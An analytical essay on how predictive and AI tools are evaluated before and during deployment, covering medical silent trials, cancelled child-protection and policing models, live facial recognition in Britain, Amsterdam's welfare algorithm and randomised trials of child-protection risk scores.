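Most published silent trials concentrate on accuracy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) searched for every such trial published since 2015. Its preprint reports that 75 of the 891 articles found met the criteria. These studies overwhelmingly reported AUC, positive predictive value and similar measures. Far fewer checked the tool's output against the clinical truth on the spot, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The studies also reported less about the people who would use the tool or how they would work with it.

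A study can report an AUC without checking the clinical truth, because calculating one requires only some record of what happened, such as a billing code, and that record may be wrong. Gallifant and colleagues cite research in which diagnosis codes captured only about 68% of immune side effects, even among those serious enough to put the patient in hospital. A silent trial that relied on such codes would count many correct detections as false alarms. The Toronto trial had a milder form of this problem. It counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, and the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

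No formal guidelines exist for silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). In it, Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says that some trials used measures with no clinical value and others did the bare minimum. The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international consortium, is writing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI in medicine.

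The case for requiring silent trials is strong if faults like the one in Toronto are common. *The silent trial* also cites the Epic sepsis model, whose poor accuracy became known only after many hospitals had adopted it. But requiring silent trials without specifying what to measure would probably produce many more AUCs and few of the missing checks.

### Two cancelled projects outside medicine

In both child protection and policing, officials abandoned a well-known model before anyone used it on real cases. The evidence against each model came from past records, so neither example was a silent trial.

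The first is AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment), which the software company SAS built for Los Angeles County's Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS). It gave each child a score from 0 to 1,000. Scores of 800 or more marked the highest risk of serious abuse. The local radio report *Can an algorithm predict child abuse?*, from KPCC, describes a test on anonymised records from 2013. The department planned to repeat the test on records from 2014 and then start a live pilot.

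Michael Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, gave the results to the county's supervisors. AURA had correctly identified 171 children at the highest risk and wrongly given high scores to another 3,829 (Nash, 2017, *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making® and Predictive Analytics*). That is a positive predictive value of about 4%, or about 22 false alarms for every child correctly identified. Nash warned that so many false alarms could overwhelm the department, and objected that SAS kept its formula secret. The department dropped the project. Nash calls it a "pilot project", but neither he nor KPCC describes any scoring of live cases.

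A department official had told KPCC that AURA identified the most serious cases 76% of the time. This was probably the sensitivity, the share of seriously abused children who got high scores. In Nash's figures, about one in 23 high scores was right, though a listener could easily take the 76% to mean that three out of four were. If both figures come from the same test, it included about 225 seriously abused children, and AURA gave high scores to 171 of them and missed 54.

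Accuracy figures for Los Angeles's newer models still cause confusion. Los Angeles County DCFS's *Report Addendum No.1* (2026) gives an AUC of 0.830 for a model that predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years of an investigation, and describes this as classifying 83% of test cases correctly. But an AUC measures how well a model ranks children, and the share it classifies correctly depends on the threshold. As AURA showed, a model can find most of the children in danger even though nearly all of its high scores are false alarms.

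The second project is the Most Serious Violence model, which a group of British police forces and the National Crime Agency developed through a joint programme, the National Data Analytics Solution. The model was supposed to score everyone named in police records on their risk of committing a first serious gun or knife offence within two years. In November 2019, the National Data Analytics Solution (2019) told the West Midlands Police ethics committee that the model was nearly ready for use.

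A briefing the following March reported that a coding error in the definition of the training data had made the model unviable as it stood. Futurism, a technology news site, quotes the briefing from documents obtained by *Wired* and says that police never used the model. The developers had trained it on two forces' past records, including crime and custody data. A later submission by the National Data Analytics Solution (2021) describes the early work, from September 2018 to April 2019, as a proof of concept and lists the model as paused. None of these accounts mentions a trial on live cases, so the error seems to have been found during development.

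In both projects, simple checks on old data were enough to stop a bad tool. AURA raised so many false alarms that any test with a realistic mix of cases would have revealed them. The police error came closer to being missed, because it surfaced only four months after officials had described the model as nearly ready.

A proper silent trial of either kind of model would be slow. A hospital knows within days whether a patient missed a scan, but a police force that scores someone's risk of violence within two years has to wait two years to check the prediction. If a child died after the software had stored a hidden score of 950, a child-protection agency would also have to explain why it had kept the score from the social worker. The usual answer, that nobody yet knew whether the scores predicted anything, is reasonable but hard to give to a family or a newspaper.

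### What hidden output cannot reveal

A silent trial cannot reveal automation bias, alert fatigue or self-fulfilling predictions, because staff never see the output. El Arab and colleagues treat silent trials as a "bridge" to live use and classify evidence from them separately from evidence gathered in live monitoring.

A silent trial also cannot show whether acting on a prediction helps, and in Zurich it apparently helped very little. From March to December 2023, a scheduling coordinator phoned some of the patients whom the model rated as high-risk to remind them of their scan. On calling days, high-risk patients were randomly assigned to get a call or not. Those from other days were placed directly in the comparison group, so the trial was only partly randomised. Of the 274 patients in the call group, 21.9% missed their appointment, compared with 22.0% of the 460 in the comparison group.

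The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect one fewer missed appointment a week, with about ten calls a week. They could have failed to detect a smaller benefit, and the result is compatible with a difference of about six percentage points in either direction. One likely reason for the disappointing result is that 42% of patients did not answer the phone. Those who answered missed fewer appointments than those who did not (18.4% against 26.7%), but they may have been more reliable anyway.

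The model's accuracy may have been another reason. On past records, 31% of the 20 patients with the highest scores each week had missed their appointment. In 2023, when the study included about 19 high-risk patients a week, only 22% of those in the comparison group missed theirs. The silent trial had shown some sign of this, since the model's rankings had become less accurate, but it could not have shown that so many patients would not answer the phone.

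In the later phase in Boston, Gallifant and colleagues asked 17 research workers to record side effects from 20 past notes, half with the system's suggestions and half without, in random order. With the suggestions, the median time per note fell by 43.5%, from about seven minutes to four. The share of notes in which a worker got all six current severity grades right rose from 19% to 26%.

Agreement between workers rose much more. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on current severity grades rose from 0.22 to 0.85 in one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 in the other. But the share of individual severity grades that were correct rose only from 80% to 84%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is what one would expect if many workers accepted the same suggestions, including the wrong ones. Gallifant and colleagues recognise this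 danger and say that their study could not distinguish better consistency from complacency. The notes also came from the older collection, on which the system had done best, so the study did not test how staff would handle the less accurate output found in the silent trial.

Supporters of silent trials reply that evaluators can do much more than calculate accuracy at this stage. McCradden and colleagues mention local fairness checks and work with patients, and the Toronto team did both. It asked families about the model after their clinic visits, and 68% of the 44 who responded supported the use of AI in their care. Others feared it would replace contact with their doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. The team used the answers to decide what to explain to patients.

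The team also broke down its second silent trial's results by sex, side of the body, make of ultrasound machine and postal area. Sensitivity was at least 95% wherever the researchers could measure it, but some groups were tiny. The tool caught all six obstructed scans from girls, but even if those scans were independent, that result would be compatible with a true sensitivity of about 61%.

User studies can also run alongside a silent trial, and they are more useful the more closely they resemble the real job. In Zurich, three schedulers gave a prototype screen filled with random data an average of 7.5 out of 9, which shows little more than that they found it pleasant to use. A more informative pilot in the London study showed doctors similar past patients, retrieved by a companion tool, for 25 intensive-care cases. The doctors rated the tool's usefulness at only 4.2 out of 10 on the day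 of admission and 4.4 two weeks later.

A stricter user study could test automation bias directly by giving staff past cases with some deliberately wrong outputs and counting how often staff accept the wrong ones. It would put no patient at risk and could run during the months of waiting for outcomes. Alert fatigue is harder to imitate because it builds up over weeks of interruptions on a busy ward.

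## Small live pilots without a control group

In a live pilot, staff see a tool's output and act on it, so evaluators can observe how the tool works in practice, which a silent trial cannot show. A nurse may distrust the tool or accept everything it suggests. Software that seemed fast in the laboratory may be too slow for a busy clinic. The people the tool is used on can also react by complaining, refusing or avoiding it.

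Most small pilots have no control group, so they cannot show what would have happened without the tool. Suppose a clinic joins a pilot because its patients wait 30 days for results, and three months later the wait is 20 days. The tool may have caused the drop, or the clinic may have joined during an unusually slow period that was about to end anyway, or hired another nurse for the pilot. If the wait at similar clinics without the tool fell from 30 days to 22 over the same months, the tool probably shortened the wait by about two days.

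The lack of a control group hardly matters for some findings. When an upload fails and a patient goes home without a result, an observer can see the cause directly. Experts can also measure a tool's accuracy by checking its answers one by one. Effects on health or crime are much harder to judge. When a city pilots a crime-prediction tool, as Chicago did, shootings may rise or fall for many reasons unrelated to the tool.

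### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses therefore photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes nurses emailing several weeks' worth of normal-looking images in one batch and typically getting the results one to two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to say whether an eye was abnormal, but they could not tell how severe the disease was.

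Google had developed software that detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in less than ten minutes. Its researchers introduced the software in 11 clinics. Over eight months they visited regularly, watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about their work.

The biggest problem was that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images and gave no result for them. Its developers had designed it to reject poor photographs, because a blur or dark patch might hide signs of disease, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures.

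The clinics also had to upload each image for processing, and several had slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., but the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours. Some patients had to come back another day, as NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports, and some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because an immediate referral could take time and money. If nurses mostly discouraged patients who lived far from a specialist, the study would have understated the hardship that referrals cause.

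When the software did work, nurses could identify a patient with signs of disease on the spot and refer them sooner. Doctors tended to dismiss the nurses' own readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse told the researchers), and several nurses hoped the software would back up those readings.

The team responded by changing the study while it was running. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside each patient's medical records, and a rejected image no longer led to an automatic referral. The team also considered training nurses to use their judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the software to cope with imperfect images.

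A companion study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), measured accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional retina specialists read every image as a safety check, so the researchers could compare the specialists with the software on the same patients. For sight-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4%, against 84.8% for the specialists. Specificity was nearly the same, at 95.4% for the software and 95.5% for the specialists.

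Those figures suggested the software was ready for national use, but they did not cover the 6 a.m. queue, which the researchers learned about by visiting. The study also referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for eye disease, poor eyesight or unreadable images. A national programme with a similar referral rate would have to find follow-up appointments for nearly one patient in three. Neither study had a comparison group of clinics without the software, so neither could show whether it prevented vision loss.

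Google went on to use the software much more widely. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a random sample of 4,537 from more than 600,000 patients in India. For severe disease, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%, and it still graded the severe cases it missed as "moderate". In Thailand, Google plans to support about a million screenings over ten years (Jackie Wang, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings*, 2025). The Indian results are reassuring about how well the software reads images, but they do not cover delays or unnecessary journeys.

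### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition on the public ten times between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the last six tests, held in Stratford, Soho and Romford from June 2018 to February 2019. Researchers sat in the control rooms, followed officers on the street and attended briefings.

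When the software matched a passer-by to someone on the watchlist, it sent an alert to the control room. Officers there compared the two pictures. If they found the match credible, they told a street team to stop the person and check their identity.

The software sent 46 alerts during the six tests. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before the street teams were in place and one that repeated an earlier match. Of the remaining 42, officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop someone in the other 26. They lost four of these people, usually in a crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the software had identified eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

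Control room staff were supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but most of the approved matches that officers could check were wrong. A silent trial could not have exposed this. Fussey and Murray saw a general presumption in favour of stopping people, which is consistent with automation bias. Officers became slightly more sceptical in the later tests.

A dispute then arose over how to calculate the error rate. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, put it at 81% by counting every alert not confirmed as correct as a mistake. That overstates what the researchers knew, because nobody checked the identities of the 16 people officers had dismissed or the four who got away. The true share of correct alerts could be anywhere from 19% to 67%, although it would reach 67% only if officers were wrong about every match they rejected.

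Evaluators of an earlier trial in South Wales instead counted an alert as false if the officers reviewing it judged it to be false. Others argue for dividing the number of false alerts by the number of faces scanned. That gives a far lower figure, because cameras can scan thousands of faces an hour and rarely send an alert. The table applies these methods to the London results, using an invented total of 50,000 scanned faces for the last method.

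| What counts as an error | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping someone who is not the person on the watchlist, as a share of completed stops | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| An alert that officers rejected | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| An alert that nobody confirmed as correct | 34 of 42 | 81% |
| A wrongful stop, as a share of all faces scanned | 14 of 50,000 | 0.03% |

The first and last rows describe the same 14 people. The 0.03% is the chance that a shopper walking past the cameras is wrongly stopped, but an officer about to stop someone needs the 64%.

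None of these rates includes wanted people who walked past unnoticed. To help measure such misses, the Met kept a second list with pictures of its own officers and technical staff. It had no comparable way to measure the benefit to policing. Officers might have found the eight people by other means, and the same teams might have made more arrests doing ordinary work.

The researchers also found problems that had little to do with the software. Officers had to assemble each watchlist by hand from several databases, so some entries were out of date. They stopped some people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for lesser ones that probably would not have put them on the list. Avoiding the cameras is a way to decline to take part in research, but it can look suspicious to a police officer. Officers stopped some people for it, and those stops are not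 counted in the 22.

During the trials, the Met tightened the criteria for its watchlists, fixed problems with officers' handheld devices and brought in better cameras. These changes were sensible, but they make it hard to explain differences between tests, especially as the watchlists ranged from 306 to 2,401 people.

Fussey and Murray concluded that a court could well find the tests unlawful, partly because no legislation explicitly authorised them. The earliest legal justification they obtained from the Met dated from July 2018, after five of the ten tests. The Met declined to respond to a draft of their report and then publicly attacked its findings. SC Media UK's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* reports that the Met plans to use the technology more widely.

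### British deployments in 2026

Smaller forces have since taken up live facial recognition. *Live facial recognition to be deployed in Bury St Edmunds* (RWSfm, 2026) reports that Suffolk's police were preparing to use it in the market town in August 2026. The same month, eight civil society groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt a proposed rollout, according to *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live Face Recognition* (Collings, 2026).

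Figures from Cambridgeshire suggest that the alerts have become much more reliable. Police there scanned 56,534 faces during two six-hour operations in Peterborough in May and June, with just under 600 people on each watchlist. McMillan (2026) reports in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* that the operations produced ten alerts, nine of which were confirmed matches. In London, only eight of 22 completed identity checks had confirmed a match.

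Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, even with so few alerts. But ten alerts are too few for a precise estimate, since nine correct out of ten is compatible with a long-run share of correct alerts anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The improvement may come from better software, shorter watchlists, a stricter threshold for sending alerts, or a combination of these.

The Peterborough figures are even less informative about bias. Fussey and Murray cite tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which the accuracy of face-matching software varied with age, gender and ethnicity. If the tenth alert in Peterborough was wrong, the operations produced one false alert in more than 56,000 faces. At that rate, police would have to scan over a million faces to collect 20 false alerts, which would still be too few to compare several ethnic groups reliably. Evaluators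 can measure bias much sooner in tests with volunteers, because they know who the volunteers are and can choose how many from each group walk past the camera.

By early October, Cambridgeshire's police had also begun using the cameras in central Cambridge. *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (Elworthy, 2026) includes the force's defence of its first operations. In November, *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* (Elworthy, 2026) reported that an independent panel would scrutinise the force's use of AI, after concerns about transparency, fairness and public trust. The panel may do useful work, but it was announced after the cameras had reached a second city.

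### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Amsterdam tried to avoid this order of events. Some welfare algorithms used by Dutch authorities had singled out innocent people in the search for fraud, and the city wanted to show that it could use one responsibly. Its model, Smart Check, flagged welfare applications that might need closer investigation, and an employee then checked them. According to the Dutch government's register of algorithms, algoritmes.overheid.nl, the model was trained on past applications and used 15 pieces of data about each new one.

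Bias here can mean that people with valid applications are investigated more often if they belong to one group than another. The city found bias when it tested the model, revised the model, and then ran a live pilot from April to August 2023. The pilot's aims were to detect more unlawful applications, investigate fewer people needlessly, reduce bias and make decisions easier to explain, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a local research platform.

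Accounts of the outcome differ. For *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2025), journalists obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. They report that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and that the city found the system neither fair nor effective enough. The final evaluation on openresearch.amsterdam appears more favourable. The model seemed to perform better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

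Small numbers could account for part of the disagreement about bias. Suppose a pilot included 200 women and 200 men with valid applications, and the model had a 10% chance of flagging each person. Chance alone would still produce a gap of more than five percentage points between the women's and men's flag rates about one time in ten. A journalist could see such a gap as bias against women, while a statistician might call the same gap inconclusive.

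The bias may also have changed direction. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post by a technology consultant named Mark, says that the model at first wrongly targeted migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women. This is weaker evidence than the journalists' investigation, but the correction described in the post, known as reweighting, could explain the change. Developers make some past cases count more than others during training, choosing the weights to balance the results on old applications. If the next year's applicants are different, the same weights can correct too little or too much.

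The city scrapped Smart Check after the pilot. It had said beforehand that it would decide then whether the new way of working was better for residents. Critics had objected to the project from the start. Braun, Geiger and Guo, in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, report that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, was alarmed to learn that an algorithm would assess every application. The city ran the pilot anyway, so the results probably mattered more to the final decision than these early objections did.

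Dropping the model was not necessarily fairer. If the model raised fewer false alarms, going back to the old method meant more needless investigations, and the employees who chose cases under that method may also have been biased. A trial that randomly assigned applications to the old or new method could have compared how many needless investigations each caused and how they were distributed across groups. Such a trial would have needed many more applications than a test of average performance.

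### Pilots that are really early rollouts

Some critics object that police forces call the start of a rollout a "pilot". Paul Wiles, then Britain's Biometrics Commissioner, told a parliamentary committee in 2019 that police tend to see a trial as "something you try before you use it operationally". Wiles thought a trial should end with an evidence-based decision about whether to go ahead. A government advisory group on biometrics ethics could not tell whether the police tests of facial recognition were operations or experiments.

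The Met's tests partly deserve this criticism. The plan included technical questions, such as how well the system worked in live use and what affected its performance. But Fussey and Murray found no clear plan for judging whether the system was useful to the police. The Met also said the tests would reassure local communities, but it apparently never measured whether they did. Without such measures or a stopping rule, it is hard to say what result would have led the force to give up the technology.

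Defenders of live pilots reply that real use exposes faults that no laboratory test would find. In April 2019, after ten public tests, the Met tried one with only volunteers on the watchlist. Its evaluators told Fussey and Murray that this test taught them little about police work. Drawing on its work in clinics, Google similarly warns in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* that good results in a controlled setting do not guarantee the same performance in real clinics.

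*Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes a pilot of AI-assisted eye screening in seven New Zealand primary care practices serving Pacific communities. Lay health workers took the pictures with mobile cameras. As in Thailand, the software could not use images that fell short of its standards, and some patients had to return for another session. The workers needed several weeks of on-site support, more than the team had planned.

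The hospital's computer systems also caused problems. Old software could not share images with other services, and staff had to enter each patient's next screening date by hand. The team worked around these problems in the small pilot, but the same workarounds would have failed in a larger programme. Testing also raised doubts about how well the tools handled differences in retinal pigmentation, even though one had been developed with New Zealand data. Dobson and colleagues believe that a full rollout without the pilot would probably have failed. They helped run the project, so they are not neutral, but the faults they list are specific and would have affected many more patients in a national programme.

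The reply makes a convincing case for watching real use, but it does not justify testing everything on the public. The London Policing Ethics Panel pointed out that the Met could have measured false matches and missed faces in a simulation with volunteers. Berlin had put volunteers on its watchlist, and US government evaluators had tested the technology in live conditions without a police response. The Met could also have checked its watchlists for outdated entries before putting up a camera. But it is hard to learn from a simulation how officers treat a stranger who avoids the cameras.

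A pilot can test a system in real use and still have a set question and an end date. Amsterdam's pilot had both, and the city could still observe how its model treated real applicants. Changes during a pilot need not be a problem if the team records them and tests the revised version again. The Thai researchers changed their referral rule because they had seen it send people on journeys they might not need. A police force could make similar changes without turning ten tests into a permanent service if the pilot had a fixed end date, followed by a decision.

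## Randomised and natural experiments in child-protection screening

Amsterdam could have learned more about its welfare model by randomly choosing which applications went through it. Three American counties have run such trials in child protection, randomly showing or withholding a predictive risk model's score when staff handled reports of abuse or neglect. A fourth county's software could show scores only in the morning, which accidentally created a rougher comparison.

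### From a phone call to a score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised access trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. A hotline worker there writes down the caller's allegations. Except in emergencies, a team of about six social workers usually discusses the report the next weekday morning. One member looks up the family's earlier contact with the agency, and the team has to agree on whether to screen the report in. It screens in about 30% of reports. Most of the other families hear nothing, and many never learn that anyone reported them.

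As in Allegheny County, the score runs from 1 to 20. It predicts whether the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. Researchers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand built the model from about 500,000 Colorado records, and its AUC is 0.76. The predicted chance of placement rises steeply near the top of the scale, from less than 0.5% at a score of 1 to 14% at 15 and 48% at 20.

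The model relies mostly on the family's history with the agency, nearly all of which staff could look up themselves, and does not use the new allegation. A child with no history may therefore get a low score even if the caller describes clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A child from a family with dozens of old reports may get a high score even if the new call describes nothing that the law counts as abuse.

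### How the counties decided who saw a score

The trial in the large Colorado county ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups the first time someone reported it during the trial, and kept it in that group for any later reports. The team's screen displayed each child's score, with the household's highest score most prominent, for only one of the groups. The main analysis covers 4,681 children from 2,832 reports. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

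Douglas County, also in Colorado, randomly assigned screening teams to work with or without the score (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*). Grimon and Mills point out that teams were reassigned each day, so a family's next report could go to a team in the other group. If half the teams had the score, a family reported three times would have an 88% chance of being screened with it at least once. This makes it hard to measure the score's effect on families over months.

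*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated a similar tool in Northampton County in a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received the score alongside the usual case records.

In the large Colorado county, the same team might discuss one family with a score and the next without, and could apply what it had learned from the scores to families without them. Such contamination would make the trial understate the tool's effect. Grimon and Mills checked whether families without scores fared differently on days when more of the other families had them. They found no sign of contamination, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. Randomising whole teams instead of families does not solve the problem if workers move between teams.

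A fault in the trial software also overwrote the group assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers had to leave out. The repair in March 2021 introduced another fault. When the records named no biological mother, the software assigned each sibling separately, but it showed scores for the whole family if any sibling was in the group with scores. A family with three such siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance of going without scores, instead of one in two. The researchers corrected for this statistically. Another 80 children in the analysis switched from the comparison group to the group with scores during the trial.

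The natural experiment took place in a large county in the western United States, which introduced its tool in December 2021. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) analysed 129,479 observations from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child in one report. They call their method difference-in-differences, which here means comparing the change in morning teams' decisions after the launch with the change in afternoon teams'.

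But according to the paper, its timestamps were also too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon sessions before the launch, which ruled out a simple version of the method. Its main regressions use only 6,845 observations. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 for both. Nobody can tell how much of that gap existed before the launch, so this study is much weaker evidence than the three randomised trials, despite its huge dataset.

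### What happened to the children

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergency visits, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see the scores (p = 0.046). For comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children whom the agency removed from home during the trial than for the others.

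Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The paper's abstract gives 29%, but its main table and conclusion give 21%. The p-value was 0.068, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of about 43% to a rise of 2%. The clearest difference was among the most severely harmed children. About 1.5% of the comparison group were in the worst 1% of the index, compared with 0.6% of the group with scores, or about 20 fewer children. The researchers had not registered that comparison in advance.

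This is moderately good evidence of a benefit. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the six declines was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers had listed the six in advance without saying how they would combine them, and counting the visits in any of the six categories gives a p-value of 0.10. Assuming that the 80 children who switched groups had no such visits also gives 0.10. Visits that doctors explicitly coded as maltreatment were rare, at about one per 100 children, and the trial had only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect on them as large as the one it measured.

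The effective sample was also smaller than 4,681 children, because siblings tend to have similar outcomes. Grimon and Mills's power calculation assumes two children per household and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.4, which gives a design effect of 1.4. On those assumptions, the sample provided about as much information as 3,300 unrelated children.

In Northampton's trial, which used a different measure of success, Baron and colleagues found that access to the score reduced later maltreatment reports. The Colorado trial found no clear change in these reports. Its estimate was a 5% fall, with a 95% interval from a 17% fall to an 8% rise, so the two trials do not contradict each other. Later reports might also fall because more children are placed in foster care, away from the parents whom callers had reported, even if some of those placements are unnecessary.

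Both trials looked at racial disparities. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened them. In the Colorado trial's main regression, teams without scores were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With scores, the gap almost disappeared. But only 170 of the 4,681 children were recorded as Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had little more than 20 children. The preregistered version of the analysis gave a smaller effect that could easily be due to chance.

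### Whether workers followed the scores

With the tool, the Colorado teams investigated about as many children as before but chose different ones. A child's chance of investigation barely depended on the score, with or without the tool. Investigators found injuries on 11% of the screened-in children when teams had seen scores, compared with 6% when they had not.

In an invented example of how this could happen, two families both have a score of 17. In one, a neighbour has repeated a complaint that the agency investigated last year. In the other, a teacher has noticed a bruise on a child whose mother's new partner has just moved in. A team that spends most of its time piecing together old records may investigate the first family because its file is thicker. If the team instead gets the history as a single number, it has more time to ask what is new and may investigate the second family, which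 leaves the scores of investigated families unchanged.

The notes from team meetings fit this explanation. When scores were available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, with a similar increase for words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Nearly all of the fall in harm occurred among children with complicated reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. However, Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any prompt to think about family history would have worked as well as the score.

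They set out the idea in a simple model. A child's true risk is r, and workers perceive m = r + ε, where ε is random noise. Their best estimate combines the average risk of all children, α, with what they perceive about this child:

estimate = (1 − γ)α + γm, where γ = Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(ε))

If the noise varies as much as the risk, γ is 0.5, and workers' estimates miss half of the variation in risk. If the tool halves the variance of the noise, γ rises to 0.67 and the share they miss falls to a third. Workers then make fewer serious misjudgements without treating the score as an instruction. The model can explain the result, but it isn't evidence for it because it assumes that the tool reduces noise.

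Most of the measured benefit occurred among children whom nobody investigated after the first report. Teams screened out 70% of the children, and with the tool the harm index of these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower, which accounts for about 0.04 of the overall fall of 0.05. According to Grimon and Mills, the average for the screened-out children fell because teams had picked out more of the endangered children for investigation, and the investigations then protected them. The same figures could arise if the group with scores happened to contain slightly safer children. However, the two groups were similar in their earlier hospital visits and other background characteristics, and the extra injuries that investigators found also favour Grimon and Mills's explanation. I find no reason in the figures to dismiss their explanation, but another trial would help.

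Researchers filmed 52 team meetings in Douglas County and got usable recordings of 41, covering 207 reports. Teams formed a view before opening the score, and if the score matched, they moved on. They found mid-range scores unhelpful, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". If a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away. One team, for example, screened out a child with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns behind it.

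Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed after a high score. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider a report of physical abuse involving unexplained cuts. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that report and proposed a single investigation.

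The figure of two changes in 207 reports understates the tool's influence, because only some of the reports went to teams that could see a score. The researchers also found no statistical link between scores and decisions, but the sample was small. The data were consistent with a ten-point higher score being associated with anything from 63% lower to 79% higher odds of investigation. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published the results of the full trial in 2025. Eiermann and colleagues, a group that includes all three, report that the trial gave suggestive evidence that teams with scores were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports.

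The transcripts show little sign of automation bias, although the tool was new and the workers knew that researchers were filming them. Workers often wrongly assumed that parents' criminal records affected the score, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials. Some of their reasons for dismissing a score were therefore probably wrong.

In the western county, the tool seems to have mainly affected decisions about lower-risk reports. Haim and Vaithianathan estimate that using it lowered the share of low-risk and medium-risk reports that teams screened in by 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the statistical model, with no clear change for high-risk reports. Their evidence that the tool reduced formal investigations of low-risk reports is weak. The estimated fall in the share investigated was 16 percentage points in the simplest model that separates risk levels, but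 only about one point with all the controls added.

The effects were strongest in the early months and then faded, even as teams consulted the tool more often. Workers may have learned from the tool and applied those lessons in the afternoon too, or they may have looked at the score and ignored it; the data are consistent with both explanations.

### Why the results differ

| County | Who saw the score | Change in decisions | Change for children |
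|---|---|---|---|
| Large Colorado county | Teams, before their discussion | Same number of investigations, with no shift towards high scores | Less hospital-recorded harm; injury admissions down 21% (p = 0.068) |
| Northampton County | Supervisors, with the case records | More services and foster placements at the highest scores | Fewer later reports |
| Douglas County | Teams, after reaching a first view | Slightly more investigations at high scores | Not covered by the transcripts |
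| Western county | Teams, in morning sessions only | Fewer low-risk and medium-risk reports screened in, with the effect fading | Unclear |

When teams saw the score may explain part of the difference between the two Colorado counties. In the large county, the team checked the score after hearing the allegation and before discussing it, so the score could influence which questions people asked. In Douglas County, the team saw the score after reaching a view, and a contrary score mostly prompted it to defend that view. No trial has compared the two orders directly, although a county could run one cheaply.

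Northampton gave the score to supervisors, who may have had more say over what happened to a family later. In the large Colorado county, investigators did not normally see the score, so it could affect services and placements only through the screening decision. Investigating more high-scoring children there might also have achieved little, because the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the previous year, and many high-scoring children already had open cases.

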